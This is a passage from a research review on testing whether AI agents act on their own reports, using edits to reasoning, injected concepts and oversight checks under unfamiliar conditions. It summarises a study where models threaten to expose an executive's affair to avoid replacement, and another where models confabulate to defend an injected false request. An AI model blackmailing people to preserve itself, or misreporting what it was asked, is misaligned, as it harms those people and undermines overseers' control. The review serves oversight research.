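After ordinary training, the reports closely tracked the neuron's natural values. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other information that usually accompanies it. The researchers then replaced the value during part of the training and rewarded models for reporting the new number, which made the reports depend much more on the neuron itself. Causal Self-Talk also uses interventions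 in training, but to strengthen the link from report to action.

The improvement didn't extend to neurons or layers that were absent from training, so the training didn't produce a general ability to report internal states. Still, the result shows that a self-report can easily be accurate without depending on the state it describes. If ordinary training can produce such a report for one neuron, accuracy is poor evidence of a causal link between a report and something as diffuse as risk preference.

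### Does concept injection avoid the problem?

Lindsey tried a different intervention in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. One of his criteria for introspection is grounding, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) restates as requiring that changing the internal property would change the report.

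If a model injected with a vector for "bread" says it is thinking about bread, causal bypassing is an obvious explanation, because steering a model towards a concept makes it talk about that concept. But a vector for bread has no evident connection to the idea of having received an injection, so it is hard to see why the vector would make the model report one unless the model had noticed the change in its own activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts an argument that this makes detecting injections the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

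The argument holds only if the vector has no other route to a "yes". Lederman and Mahowald looked for such a route in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer of the network, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

Lederman and Mahowald then asked questions whose answer was clearly no. At many layers, injected models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at one of the best settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. So injections also produce "yes" answers by making the model more willing to affirm strange claims. At some layers, however, the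 model affirmed its own injection more often than any of these claims, and they conclude that a genuine effect remains there.

The models may detect very little about the injected concept. Qwen named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models notice something unusual without knowing what it is. When they put the concept word into the conversation before asking, it helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.

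In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) present evidence that a model's response can reveal more of the content. They injected one of nine concepts into a smaller Qwen model and measured how much its response revealed about which one it was. With a prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, the response carried 1.05 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being steered towards it, which is the bypassing problem again.

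A model can also contain information that it fails to report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), probes of open-weight models' activity detected with 75% to 95.8% accuracy whether an intervention had taken place, although the models' own reports were poor. Ferrara locates the failure between the internal state and the verbal report. Fine-tuning one model on this kind of report made its reports almost perfect, even for new directions of intervention.

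All these experiments test the link from a model's internal state to its report. Even a perfect result would not show whether reporting an injection changes what the model does. Tang and colleagues also point out that a model reporting only artificial changes may be detecting anomalies without being able to read its ordinary states, which are what an overseer usually wants to know about.

### Models that defend an injected belief

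Changing a model's internal state sometimes changes its report and its action together, and the model then defends both. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered reasoning models' internal representation of what the user had asked for. The models nearly always worked on the false request. When asked to repeat the request, they usually gave the false version too.

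Warnings rarely restored the original task, even when they named it. Some models explained the conflict by deciding that the user had been confused or had changed their mind. Warned models sometimes mentioned the true topic when repeating the request, but even then their answers usually followed the false one. This suggests that a model's reports are only weakly linked to its actions, although Ou changed the internal state rather than the report.

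In Lindsey's experiments, models sometimes noticed that a concept was foreign. Ou suggests that his models couldn't do this because the change affected their representation of the request, so they had nothing reliable to compare it with. Ou's models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks involved short poems, and a model without reasoning training showed the effect only weakly. It is not yet known whether frontier models would notice such a change.

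An overseer who checked only whether the model's action matched its report would have found nothing wrong here. The report differed from the original request, and the overseer would have needed a copy of that request from outside the model to detect the difference.

### Do stated motives drive harmful choices?

A goal is an outcome an agent is trying to achieve, and a motive is its reason for a particular choice. Both are harder to test than a location. A goal such as "keep the customer satisfied" affects many decisions and could justify a refund, a replacement or an apology. Different goals can also lead to the same action.

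With a language model, an edited goal may also work as an instruction. If an overseer writes "my goal is to save money" into an agent's reasoning and the agent starts buying cheaper products, the edit has influenced it, but the agent may just be obeying the new sentence. That doesn't show that the goal it reported earlier had been guiding its purchases.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a stated motive in four reasoning models. In its fictional scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to erase and replace the model. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair, and their reasoning includes sentences about putting their own survival first.

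To find out whether such sentences matter, the researchers had the model continue its reasoning many times from the point just before a sentence, a method called resampling. From each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. They sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the replacement to explicit blackmail, and measured how much the distribution of outcomes changed when the model wrote something else in place of the sentence.

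A model may drop a sentence and then express the same idea two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and compared only those continuations with the originals. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, sooner than any other kind of sentence.

Their absence hardly affected the outcome. The distribution changed by a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible outcomes, a shift from 50% to 46% would give about 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had larger effects.

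This tests the link between report and action by removing the report. The result suggests that the models would have made the same threats without stating the motive, but it doesn't show that they had no such motive. A model can still read in the emails that it will be erased, so the motive could influence its decision without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues call the result a "null finding" and note that internal representations may differ from what models write.

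They also compared ways of inserting sentences meant to discourage harmful behaviour, for example by expressing doubt or mentioning consequences. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on how often models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail. The difference was smaller in the text immediately around the insertion, where the plan shifted after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones. Models often seem to have responded briefly to a handwritten sentence and then returned to their earlier plan.

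If an overseer types a new goal into an agent's reasoning and the agent's behavior doesn't change, the unfamiliar wording may be the reason. It would be better for the overseer to have the agent generate many statements of its goal, then choose one with the required meaning. This works only if the agent sometimes produces such a statement without help, and it takes a lot of computation.

A test of motives also needs a situation where different motives call for different actions. In the blackmail scenario, the replacement system will have different priorities, so a model could resist either to survive or to protect the company's existing strategy. If the replacement shared the old priorities, a model that cared only about the strategy should accept it, while one that cared about its own survival should still object. The overseer could then predict the effect of changing the stated motive.

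### Telling a followed goal from a recited one

The four-room agent can illustrate how several predictions together test a goal. Suppose the agent is in the middle room, the object is in the red room, and a charger is in the yellow room. The agent's battery is at 60%, which is enough for either task. It reports the goal "fetch the object, then recharge", and the overseer replaces this with "recharge fully, then fetch the object".

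The overseer prepares four kinds of fork and predicts which outer room the agent will enter first:

| Situation | Follows the new goal | Only recites the new goal | Runs a fixed errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | Yellow | Red | Yellow |
| The yellow door is locked, but the green room leads to the yellow one | Green | Red | None: it waits at the yellow door |
| The agent has just seen the charger in the blue room | Blue | Red | Yellow |
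| The battery is already full | Red | Red | Yellow |

An agent that only recites the new goal repeats it when asked but still acts on the old one. An agent that runs a fixed errand has taken the edit to mean "go to the yellow room". Testing in only one situation could mislead the overseer. In the unchanged building, running the errand would look the same as pursuing the goal, and with a full battery, reciting the goal would look the same as following it.

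The sequence yellow, green, blue, red is much more informative, because an agent that entered a random room in each situation would produce it with probability (¼)⁴ = 1/256. Each situation would still need repeated forks and unedited controls.

Two more controls would help interpret the result. The overseer could insert the same sentence as a description of another robot's goal. If the agent still headed for the charger, it would be reacting to the mention of charging, not to a statement of its own goal. In other forks, the overseer could delete the original goal without replacing it. If the agent still fetched the object first, it would not have needed the statement to do so. Its goal might come from the user's instructions or from an internal state that the report merely describes.

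None of this fully separates a goal from an instruction. A capable agent told by its user to "recharge fully, then fetch the object" would also enter yellow, green, blue and red in the four situations. The difference hardly matters to an overseer who wants to redirect the agent, because the edit works either way, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know why the agent was fetching the object.

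## Why would the check matter most in unfamiliar conditions?

Most of the tests described so far took place in conditions much like those the agents and models had trained on. Roy and colleagues expect the check to be most useful elsewhere, but they make the claim in a single sentence and don't argue for it. The argument might go like this:

1. In training, an agent's reports and actions can agree because both track the same facts, even if the actions don't depend on the reports.
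2. New conditions can separate those facts, and the agreement then ends.
3. A long record of agreement in training is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do in new conditions.
4. The overseer may be unable to build a new record of which reports are right, because nobody has labelled the new situations with the right answers.
5. Replacing the report tests the dependence in the situation at hand, and the overseer can score the result without knowing the true state of the world.

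Research on robots supports the first step. *ARC* (2026), which describes a way of training robots that reason in text, warns that a model can satisfy its language objective while still predicting its actions from vision. Its text and movements would then agree because both fit the scene.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a pattern that fits this. Their simulated robot writes a short piece of reasoning before each batch of ten movements. They replaced the names of objects in this reasoning with other names and left the user's instruction alone. On ten tasks that all share one scene, where only language can tell the robot what to do, success fell by 19.3 percentage points. On another ten, where the scene largely determines the task, it fell by only 4.7 points. The robot's reasoning may match its movements just as well in the second group, but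 the movements depend on it much less. (Trinh and colleagues didn't test the difference between the groups statistically.)

### A landmark that moves

Suppose several agents train in the four-room building, where a lamp always stands beside the object. All learn to report the object's location accurately. The first agent acts on its report, while the second ignores its report and heads for the lamp. In 1,000 trials, each agent reports the right room and goes there every time.

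With no disagreements in 1,000 trials, the overseer can be 95% confident that an agent's true rate of disagreement is below about 0.3%, since 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003. This holds for both agents, but only in conditions like those of the trials, where the lamp always stood beside the object.

The agents then move to a dimly lit copy of the building, where the object is in the red room and someone has put the lamp in the green room. A third agent joins them. It acts on its report in ordinary light but follows the lamp in dim light. All three still report "red". The table shows which room each agent enters, with and without an edit that replaces "red" with "blue":

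| Agent | Training building, no edit | Training building, edited | Dim building, no edit | Dim building, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its report | Red | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Follows the lamp | Red | Red | Green | Green |
| Switches in dim light | Red | Blue | Green | Green |

The overseer can score the edited trials without knowing where the object is. An agent passes if it goes to the blue room, whether or not the object is there. To score the accuracy of the reports, the overseer would have to search the building.

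As the table shows, the check exposes the second agent even in the training building, so the overseer could sensibly have run it there before the lamp moved. But finding out that the agent ignores its report would have made little practical difference there, because the overseer could still predict where it would go by reading the report. The check should be run again in the new place because the third agent passes in the training building and fails in the dim one.

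The edit tells the overseer more when the agent's report and action still agree. When they disagree, the overseer can see the problem without an edit. In the dim building, an unedited fork of the second agent reports "red" and walks to the green room, which is warning enough. But if the lamp had happened to be in the red room, all three agents would have reported "red" and gone there, and only an edit could have shown which of them were following the lamp.

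Researchers face the same problem with real robot programs, where an object's identity and position usually go together. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) aims to distinguish the internal activity that determines which object a robot selects from the activity that determines where it reaches. Changing the noun in an instruction redirects the reach because the robot selects a different object, while changing the image can redirect it because the same object appears to be somewhere else. The study therefore compares situations that differ in both instruction and layout but place the two target objects in the same location. This deliberately breaks the usual link between object and place, whereas the move to the dim building accidentally broke the link between object and lamp.

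### Does the dependence survive the change?

An overseer could safely run the check once, in a laboratory, and rely on the result everywhere else if a cause always had the same effect in new surroundings. Researchers who study causation often assume that the relation between an effect and its direct causes stays the same even when the causes take on unusual values. A light switch, for example, works at night as well as by day.

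The third agent appears to violate the assumption, because its report affects its action only in ordinary light. Counting the light as another cause of the action could preserve the assumption, but it wouldn't help the overseer, who doesn't know in advance which features of the new place matter.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, build a method on this assumption and discuss its limits. They want to choose good worked examples, written by a language model, to put into later prompts. The usual filter keeps an example if its final answer is right. But the model may have reached the answer first and then written some reasoning to fit it. Let x be the problem, r the reasoning and y the answer. The two possibilities are:

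reasoning produces the answer: P(x, r, y) = P(x) · P(r | x) · P(y | r)
answer comes first: P(x, r, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

For any pattern of problems, reasoning and answers that the first process produces, some version of the second produces the same pattern, so no number of observed examples can distinguish them. If someone replaces the reasoning with a new r, the answer follows P(y | r) in the first process but still follows P(y | x) in the second. The agent that acts on its report and the one that follows the lamp are an example of this difference.

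Ye, Liu and colleagues look for reasoning of the first kind by having a model turn each piece of reasoning into a short program. They then run the program with the details of similar problems, usually three. In mathematics, they keep the example only if every answer is right. Compared with the usual filter, examples chosen this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on familiar school mathematics and by 7.2 points on a harder variant with two added clauses per problem. The gains for Llama 3 8B were 0.2 and 0.8 points, so the advantage under unfamiliar conditions was not consistent.

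They describe such invariance as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. Their test can miss any factor that acts the same way across all the similar problems, just as a test in the training building would miss the lamp if nobody edited the report.

Even the word "necessary" depends on the paper's definition of faithful reasoning, which requires the reasoning to give the right answer for every problem of the same kind. A model that uses a bad shortcut and describes it accurately would fail. Because an interpreter runs the program, the test shows whether the reasoning works on other problems, but not whether the model relied on it. The test also needs the right answers to those problems, so it wouldn't help an overseer who doesn't have them.

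The influence of written reasoning can change even within one decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moves through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. They interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence claiming that its second-choice action was correct. This sentence changed the model's preferred action every time when the model had assigned a probability below 70% to the action it eventually took, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of all cases. The added sentence recommended an action instead of reporting a fact, but the result suggests that an overseer who checked the same agent twice, a few seconds apart, could get different results.

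An overseer who runs the check on the spot only has to assume that the real agent will respond as its forks did a moment earlier, not that a dependence found in the laboratory also holds in the dim building. This is probably the strongest reason to value a check that works while the agent is running.

### Knowing what a report means in a new place

The overseer needs to know what each reported value implies, but not the true state of the world. Suppose decorators have repainted the building, and the room that used to be blue is now green. If the overseer changes the report to "blue", the agent might look for blue walls or go to the room that was blue during training. An overseer who expects the agent to look for blue walls would count going to the old room as a failure, although the agent's action depends entirely on its report.

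The overseer could learn the meanings from the agent's behaviour, using some forks to see where each injected value sends the agent and others to test whether the pattern repeats. If "blue" reliably leads to the green-painted room and each of the other values leads to a different room, the agent is following its report with an outdated meaning. If every value leads to the same room, the report probably has no effect on where the agent goes. This method takes more forks and would be much harder to use for a reported goal, which can affect many actions at once.

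The new place may also contain things the agent has no way to report. The one-hot messages in DaxDucks, for example, could encode only four locations. If the dim building had a fifth outer room, an agent using those messages couldn't report that the object was there, and the overseer couldn't inject that location either.

The reports themselves may get worse too, and the check can't detect that. Roy and colleagues don't establish how well their method works where nobody has supervised the reports, but they suggest that training on a mix of labelled and unlabelled data, or building some structure into the reports, might help.

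### Acting on a false report

If an agent's reports become less accurate in new conditions, acting on them can make its behaviour worse. Suppose the first agent misreads what it sees in the dim building and reports the right room only 60% of the time. It acts on every report, so it finds the object on its first try 60% of the time. The agent that ignores its reports and follows the lamp would do better if the lamp still stood beside the object.

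Commitment helps only if someone can correct the mistakes. If the overseer notices half of the first agent's false reports and replaces them with true ones, the agent's success rate rises to 80%.

The robot that Trinh and colleagues tested shows both effects. In their main experiment, on the ten tasks that share a scene, it succeeded 97.3% of the time when nobody interfered. When they put the wrong object names in its reasoning but kept the instruction correct, success fell to 76.5%. They watched five of these runs, all on the same task. Two failed, and in both the robot acted on the object named in the altered reasoning.

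They also reversed the test by putting the wrong object in the instruction. When the robot wrote its own reasoning from that instruction, it completed the original task only 11.5% of the time. When they inserted the reasoning it would have written from the correct instruction, success rose to 59.3%, with gains on all ten tasks. So inserted reasoning can either lower or raise this robot's success rate.

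However, the robot only partly followed its reasoning. It still completed the original task in about three-quarters of the runs with false reasoning, and true reasoning made up for only part of the damage from a false instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the robot's success rate with a false instruction and true reasoning would be 5 to 15 percentage points below normal, but it was 38 points below. They scored only success on the original task, so some failures may reflect confusion rather than obedience to the false text. Many of the substituted names also referred to objects that weren't in the scene, so the robot could not have acted on them.

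Other agents seem to rely on their reasoning more completely. Trinh and colleagues cite a study in which a robot program called GraspVLA received reasoning about one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed one.

Okcu and colleagues did something similar in their grid by giving the model part of its reasoning from a different decision. The model then tended to follow that reasoning, even though it was meant for another position. On average, it gave the action from the other decision a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the action it had originally chosen in its present position.

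If an agent passes the test in unfamiliar conditions, it is more urgent to check its report against the world, because a false report is then likely to cause a wrong action.

### Robots that depart from their written plans

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied robots that write a plan and then fail to carry it out, which they describe as especially common in unfamiliar conditions. In one example, a simulated robot plans to pick up a can of soup but grasps the cream cheese. The robot writes its plan as a list of steps, notes which are done and states the next one. On familiar tasks, one version of the robot wrote the right plan every time, and most of its failures came from its movements.

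Their method, SEAL, adds a check after each planning step:

1. The robot generates ten candidate sequences of movements for the same step of the plan.
2. Ten copies of the simulator run the sequences to predict their outcomes.
3. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, judges whether each outcome achieves the planned step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

The method requires no further training of the robot. Wu and colleagues compared the same robot with and without it on ten familiar tasks and on four altered versions of them. Two versions changed the language, by rewording the instructions or by describing the objects differently. A third added or replaced objects that weren't part of the task, and a fourth changed the background and camera angle. They also tried thirteen new tasks that combined skills from training, such as putting two objects in a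 basket that had never appeared together in an instruction. Each task had 50 trials. The table gives average success rates, and the last column is calculated from these rounded averages:

| Conditions | Without SEAL | With SEAL | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% | 8 | 73% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% | 9 | 64% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% | 10 | 53% |
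| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% | 7 | 78% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% | 20 | 27% |
| New combinations of skills | 38% | 53% | 15 | 24% |

SEAL's gains were largest where the robot had the most trouble, which supports the view that comparing actions with plans is more valuable in unfamiliar conditions. But unfamiliarity alone didn't increase the gains. When the scene contained other objects, the robot did slightly better than on the familiar tasks, and SEAL helped slightly less.

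The last column shows that SEAL removed about three-quarters of the failures on familiar tasks but only about a quarter when the camera moved or the skills were combined in new ways. It prevented more failures in these unfamiliar conditions mainly because there were many more to prevent.

These experiments support the need for some check on whether a robot follows its plan, but they don't test the check that Roy and colleagues proposed. Wu and colleagues compared outcomes with the plan the robot had written and selected a match, but they never edited a plan. A robot could produce ten sequences without using its plan, and GPT-4o might still find one that happened to fit.

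The combined system probably depends on the plan, since GPT-4o uses it to choose between sequences. If an overseer changed "soup" to "butter", GPT-4o would presumably reject sequences that ended with soup in the gripper. The robot would then follow the new plan if at least one sequence picked up the butter. This dependence would come from outside the model, as with the software rule for confidence.

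SEAL also relies on an accurate simulation. In these experiments, the copies of the simulator matched the robot's surroundings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned model or a digital replica could do the same job in the real world, but these are likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar places, where the check is supposed to help most. The judge, GPT-4o, also sometimes had difficulty telling whether the gripper was touching an object, and it is unclear whether such judges remain accurate in new conditions.

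### Unable or not committed?

A robot that doesn't do what its report implies may lack commitment or ability. The two are easy to confuse in unfamiliar conditions, because robots also become clumsier there.

Wu and colleagues note that SEAL can't succeed if none of the candidate action sequences is any good, and the results for individual tasks suggest how much this matters. When the robot was asked to put the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket, a new combination, SEAL raised success from 30% to 82%. The robot could evidently do the task but often needed help picking the right attempt. For the milk and the butter, success rose only from 0% to 4%. A similar robot that doesn't write plans managed 24%, so the task was possible, but this robot rarely produced a sequence that worked.

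More attempts don't always settle the question. If the overseer makes ten forks of the agent that follows the lamp, all ten may walk to the green room, even though they could easily walk to the red one. A robot that never does what its plan requires could be aiming at something else every time.

Okcu and colleagues distinguish three reasons for a bad action: the agent may be wrong about its situation, it may prefer the wrong outcome, or it may fail to turn what it knows into the right choice. In three of their examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but chose that direction anyway. Physical clumsiness can't explain this, since the model only had to name one of four moves. However, they obtained the reports by asking separate questions about the same position. The model didn't have the reports when it chose, so these cases don't show that it would have ignored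 them if it had.

The overseer can distinguish inability from lack of commitment by trying to produce the implied action another way in the same conditions. Suppose that changing the report to "blue" gets the agent into the blue room in only 4 of 20 forks. In another 20 forks, the overseer leaves the report alone and has the user tell the agent directly to enter the blue room. If the agent gets there 5 times, the dim light or a narrow doorway is probably stopping it, and the low score is little evidence about its commitment. If it gets there 18 times, it can reach the room but usually doesn't act on the edited report.

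The direct instruction may fail if the agent ignores instructions. To show that an agent that follows the lamp can walk to the blue room, the overseer would have to move the lamp there in a fork, which requires already suspecting that the agent follows the lamp.

It also helps to record both what the agent attempts and what it achieves. An agent that turns towards the blue room and gets stuck in the doorway has responded to the edit, but a score based on the next room it enters would count this as a failure. When writing down predictions beforehand, the overseer should also define what counts as an attempt, because a clumsy robot's first few movements could seem to point almost anywhere.

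## When does the check give the wrong answer?

The check can be wrong in two directions. In a false pass, an agent follows an edited report during the test, although its ordinary actions don't depend on its reports. The overseer may then count on a correction that won't work. In a false failure, the agent doesn't follow the edit, although its ordinary actions do depend on its reports, and the overseer may give up a useful means of control. (A robot that can't carry out the implied action also fails, but a direct instruction can reveal that.)

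### A test that wipes the memory

In DaxDucks, every injected message came with a memory reset, whereas a working agent would keep its memory. A high score therefore shows that the agent follows a message when it has little else to go on, but not whether it would do so with its memory intact.

An agent could pass the DaxDucks test every time by using the message only when its memory is blank. Editing its report in ordinary running would then do nothing, because the agent would rely on its memory instead. Causal Self-Talk, at least as the experiments used it, does little to discourage this rule. The message is the agent's only source after a swap, but the rest of the time it nearly always agrees with the memory. The agent therefore loses nothing by ignoring the message then, and may even do better if the message is less accurate than the memory.

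Roy and colleagues note that CST-RL in its simplest form amounts to dropout on the whole memory. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns to manage without them. But an agent that can manage without its memory may still prefer to use it.

A test with the memory intact would help to settle this. Suppose the agent has seen the object in the red room and reports "red". The table shows where three kinds of agent would go:

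| Agent | Memory wiped, message says "blue" | Memory intact, message says "blue" | Memory intact, message deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the message | Blue | Blue | Searches |
| Uses the message only if its memory is blank | Blue | Red | Red |
| Never uses the message | Searches | Red | Red |

If the test wipes the agent's memory, it can't distinguish an agent that always follows the message from one that uses it only as a fallback. Leaving the memory intact avoids this problem and also matches real use, where an overseer would correct a delivery robot's wrong address without erasing its memory.

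During training, however, the agents in DaxDucks rarely received a message that contradicted a full memory. An agent that went to the red room might be relying on its memory or just be confused by the contradiction. A compromise is to restore the agent's memory from just before it looked into the red room. The agent then keeps the rest of its experience, including which parcels it has delivered, but remembers nothing that contradicts "blue". If it follows the message with this memory but not with the intact one, the contradiction probably causes the difference.

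Causal bypassing can cause a similar false pass in tests of self-reports.

### Internal states the network never produces

An edit can also put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose we plot a network's natural states for one kind of input as points in a disc of radius r. If an experimenter combines the horizontal position of a point at the far right of the disc with the vertical position of a point at the top, the new point is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this happens for nearly any shape if the experimenter tries enough combinations. They also found that three widely used editing techniques produced states outside the natural range.

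Many of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the edit changes nothing downstream.

An edit can also cause a false pass by activating a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that adds up the activity of three units and classifies an input as A if the total is above zero, and otherwise as B. One natural A input activates only the first unit, and another activates only the second. The two natural B inputs activate none. The experimenter then adds the average difference between the A and B states to the state for a B input, and the network answers A, as predicted. But for one of the two B inputs, the whole total comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. The experimenter would wrongly think they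 had found how the network recognises A.

Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the edited input gives the answer A until a number representing the context rises above 0.75, then gives a third answer, C. No natural input gives C while that number is below 1. Similarly, an edit to an agent's internal record might send it to the blue room as predicted but make it behave strangely once inside.

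Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their edits depart from natural states and repeat the same edit in several contexts, although nobody can test every context. They trained an editing method to stay near natural states. On artificial data, this training reduced one measure of departure from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. Edits with smaller departures also tended to work better on classes that the method hadn't trained on. But the researchers have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and they say that smaller departures reduce the risk without eliminating it.

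Keeping an edit among the natural states can also cause problems. In the tiny network, moving the edited state to the nearest blend of natural A states stops the network from answering A. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original result was an artefact, but the blend lies halfway between the two natural A states and its total is zero, so the network would classify even an average A as B. Copying a complete state from a moment when the agent really did report "blue" would be safer, but it also replaces everything else in the agent's memory.

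### Weighing the message against what the agent sees

An agent that takes its report into account may still have good reason to reject an edit. Suppose there are only two rooms, red and blue, and the object is equally likely to be in either. The agent sees the object in the red room, and such observations are right 99% of the time. It then receives the message "blue", and messages are right 90% of the time. The two sources are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.

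Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each piece of evidence:

odds of red to blue = (0.50 / 0.50) × (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 99 / 9 = 11

Red is 11 times as likely as blue, so the agent should go to the red room and will fail the check. If it had seen nothing, the odds would be 9 to 1 in favour of blue, and it should follow the message. The table gives the result for observations of different quality:

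| What the agent has seen | Odds of red to blue | Probability of blue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 90% | Blue |
| Object in red, right 80% of the time | 4 to 9 | 69% | Blue |
| Object in red, right 90% of the time | 1 to 1 | 50% | Either |
| Object in red, right 99% of the time | 11 to 1 | 8% | Red |

The agent applies the same rule in every row and the message always has the same strength, so whether the agent passes depends on what it has seen. A sensible agent might therefore respond more to edits in dim light, where it sees less well, without having become more committed in general.

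Whether the failure is an error depends on what the overseer wants to know. If the question is whether the agent will obey a correction right now, the check gives the correct answer, which is no. But the overseer would be wrong to conclude from the last row that the agent never uses its report.

The calculation assumes that the message is independent evidence, but an agent ordinarily makes its report from its memory, which already includes the observation. If the agent saw the object in the red room and then reported "red", multiplying would give odds of 99 × 9 = 891 to 1, when they should still be 99 to 1. A sensible agent with a reliable memory would therefore give its own report no extra weight. The report becomes useful evidence only when someone with other information has corrected it, and the agent may be unable to tell when that has happened.

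If an overseer tests an agent with messages that name one of the two rooms at random, the messages are right only half the time and provide no evidence. An agent that learned this from experience should ignore all such messages, including true corrections. Testing on forks avoids this problem, because the overseer discards the forks and the working agent remembers nothing of the test. If the working agent receives only carefully checked corrections, they can also become strong enough evidence to override what it sees. A message that is right 99.9% of the time would outweigh an observation that is right 99% of the time by about 10 to 1, provided the agent has learned how reliable these messages are.

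The overseer can avoid mistaking good sense for a lack of commitment by running some forks from before the agent saw the object and others from after. The overseer can also read the agent's next report. If the agent changes its report back to "red" and walks to the red room, it has rejected the edit, but its action still agrees with its new report. If it continues to report "blue" while walking to the red room, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't act on what it reports.

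### Components that take over

The edit may also cause another part of the network to take over from the part it disturbed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that several attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, copy "Mary" to the end. When they disabled these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so.

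*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model given prompts that ask for facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer, and some layers that usually weaken the answer weakened it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost signal. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, so it didn't learn to compensate that way.

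They illustrate the effect with a simple formula. Let u be the input and let x be a component that normally equals u. The output is

y = x + f(x, u), where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

If u is 5, the output is normally 5 + 0 = 5, and x supplies all of it. Setting x to zero gives 0 + 5 = 5, the same output, so x appears to have no effect on it.

In real networks the compensation is only partial. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it in models of several families and sizes, but its strength varied from prompt to prompt and it sometimes overshot. These studies disabled parts of a network instead of editing a report, but an agent could do something similar. If the overseer deletes "red" from the agent's notes, the agent might look up the location in its memory and still go to the red room, even though it would normally have used the notes.

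An overseer can fix this by holding the rest of the network at its values from the unedited run. In the formula, this keeps f at 0, so setting x to zero changes the output from 5 to 0, which shows how much x was contributing. McGrath and colleagues call this change the direct effect, and they call the change when the rest of the network can respond the total effect. The overseer needs the direct effect to learn why the agent acted as it did, but the total effect to learn whether a correction will work, because the backup will still be present when the correction is made.

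### Editing one copy of a number

*Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University manuscript by Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), argues that editing a model's written reasoning can itself change how much the model relies on it. The researchers studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, added three-digit numbers. Part of its reasoning might read "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611, which implies that the next result should be 641. Over 256 such problems, the model wrote the implied result only 21.1% of the time.

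They suspected that the model had shifted its attention away from the edited number. Attention is how strongly the model draws on each earlier part of the text. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other, unedited problems and forced it to use those patterns on the edited ones. It then wrote the implied result 73.3% of the time. As a control, they forced it to use attention patterns from edited problems instead, and the rate was 14.7%, so forcing attention in itself can't explain the increase.

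Kang and colleagues conclude that the model may rely on a step in ordinary running and stop relying on it once someone edits it. That would make the original 21.1% largely a false failure. But their supplementary results suggest a simpler remedy than freezing attention. The number 511 appears twice, and the results depended on which copies they changed:

| Copies of the number changed | Model wrote the implied result |
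|---|---|
| First only | 9.4% |
| Second only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

With both copies changed, the text read 111 + 400 = 611, which is plainly wrong, and the model continued from it every time. Changing the last two statements of the sum changed the final answer 99.2% of the time, while changing only the last one never did.

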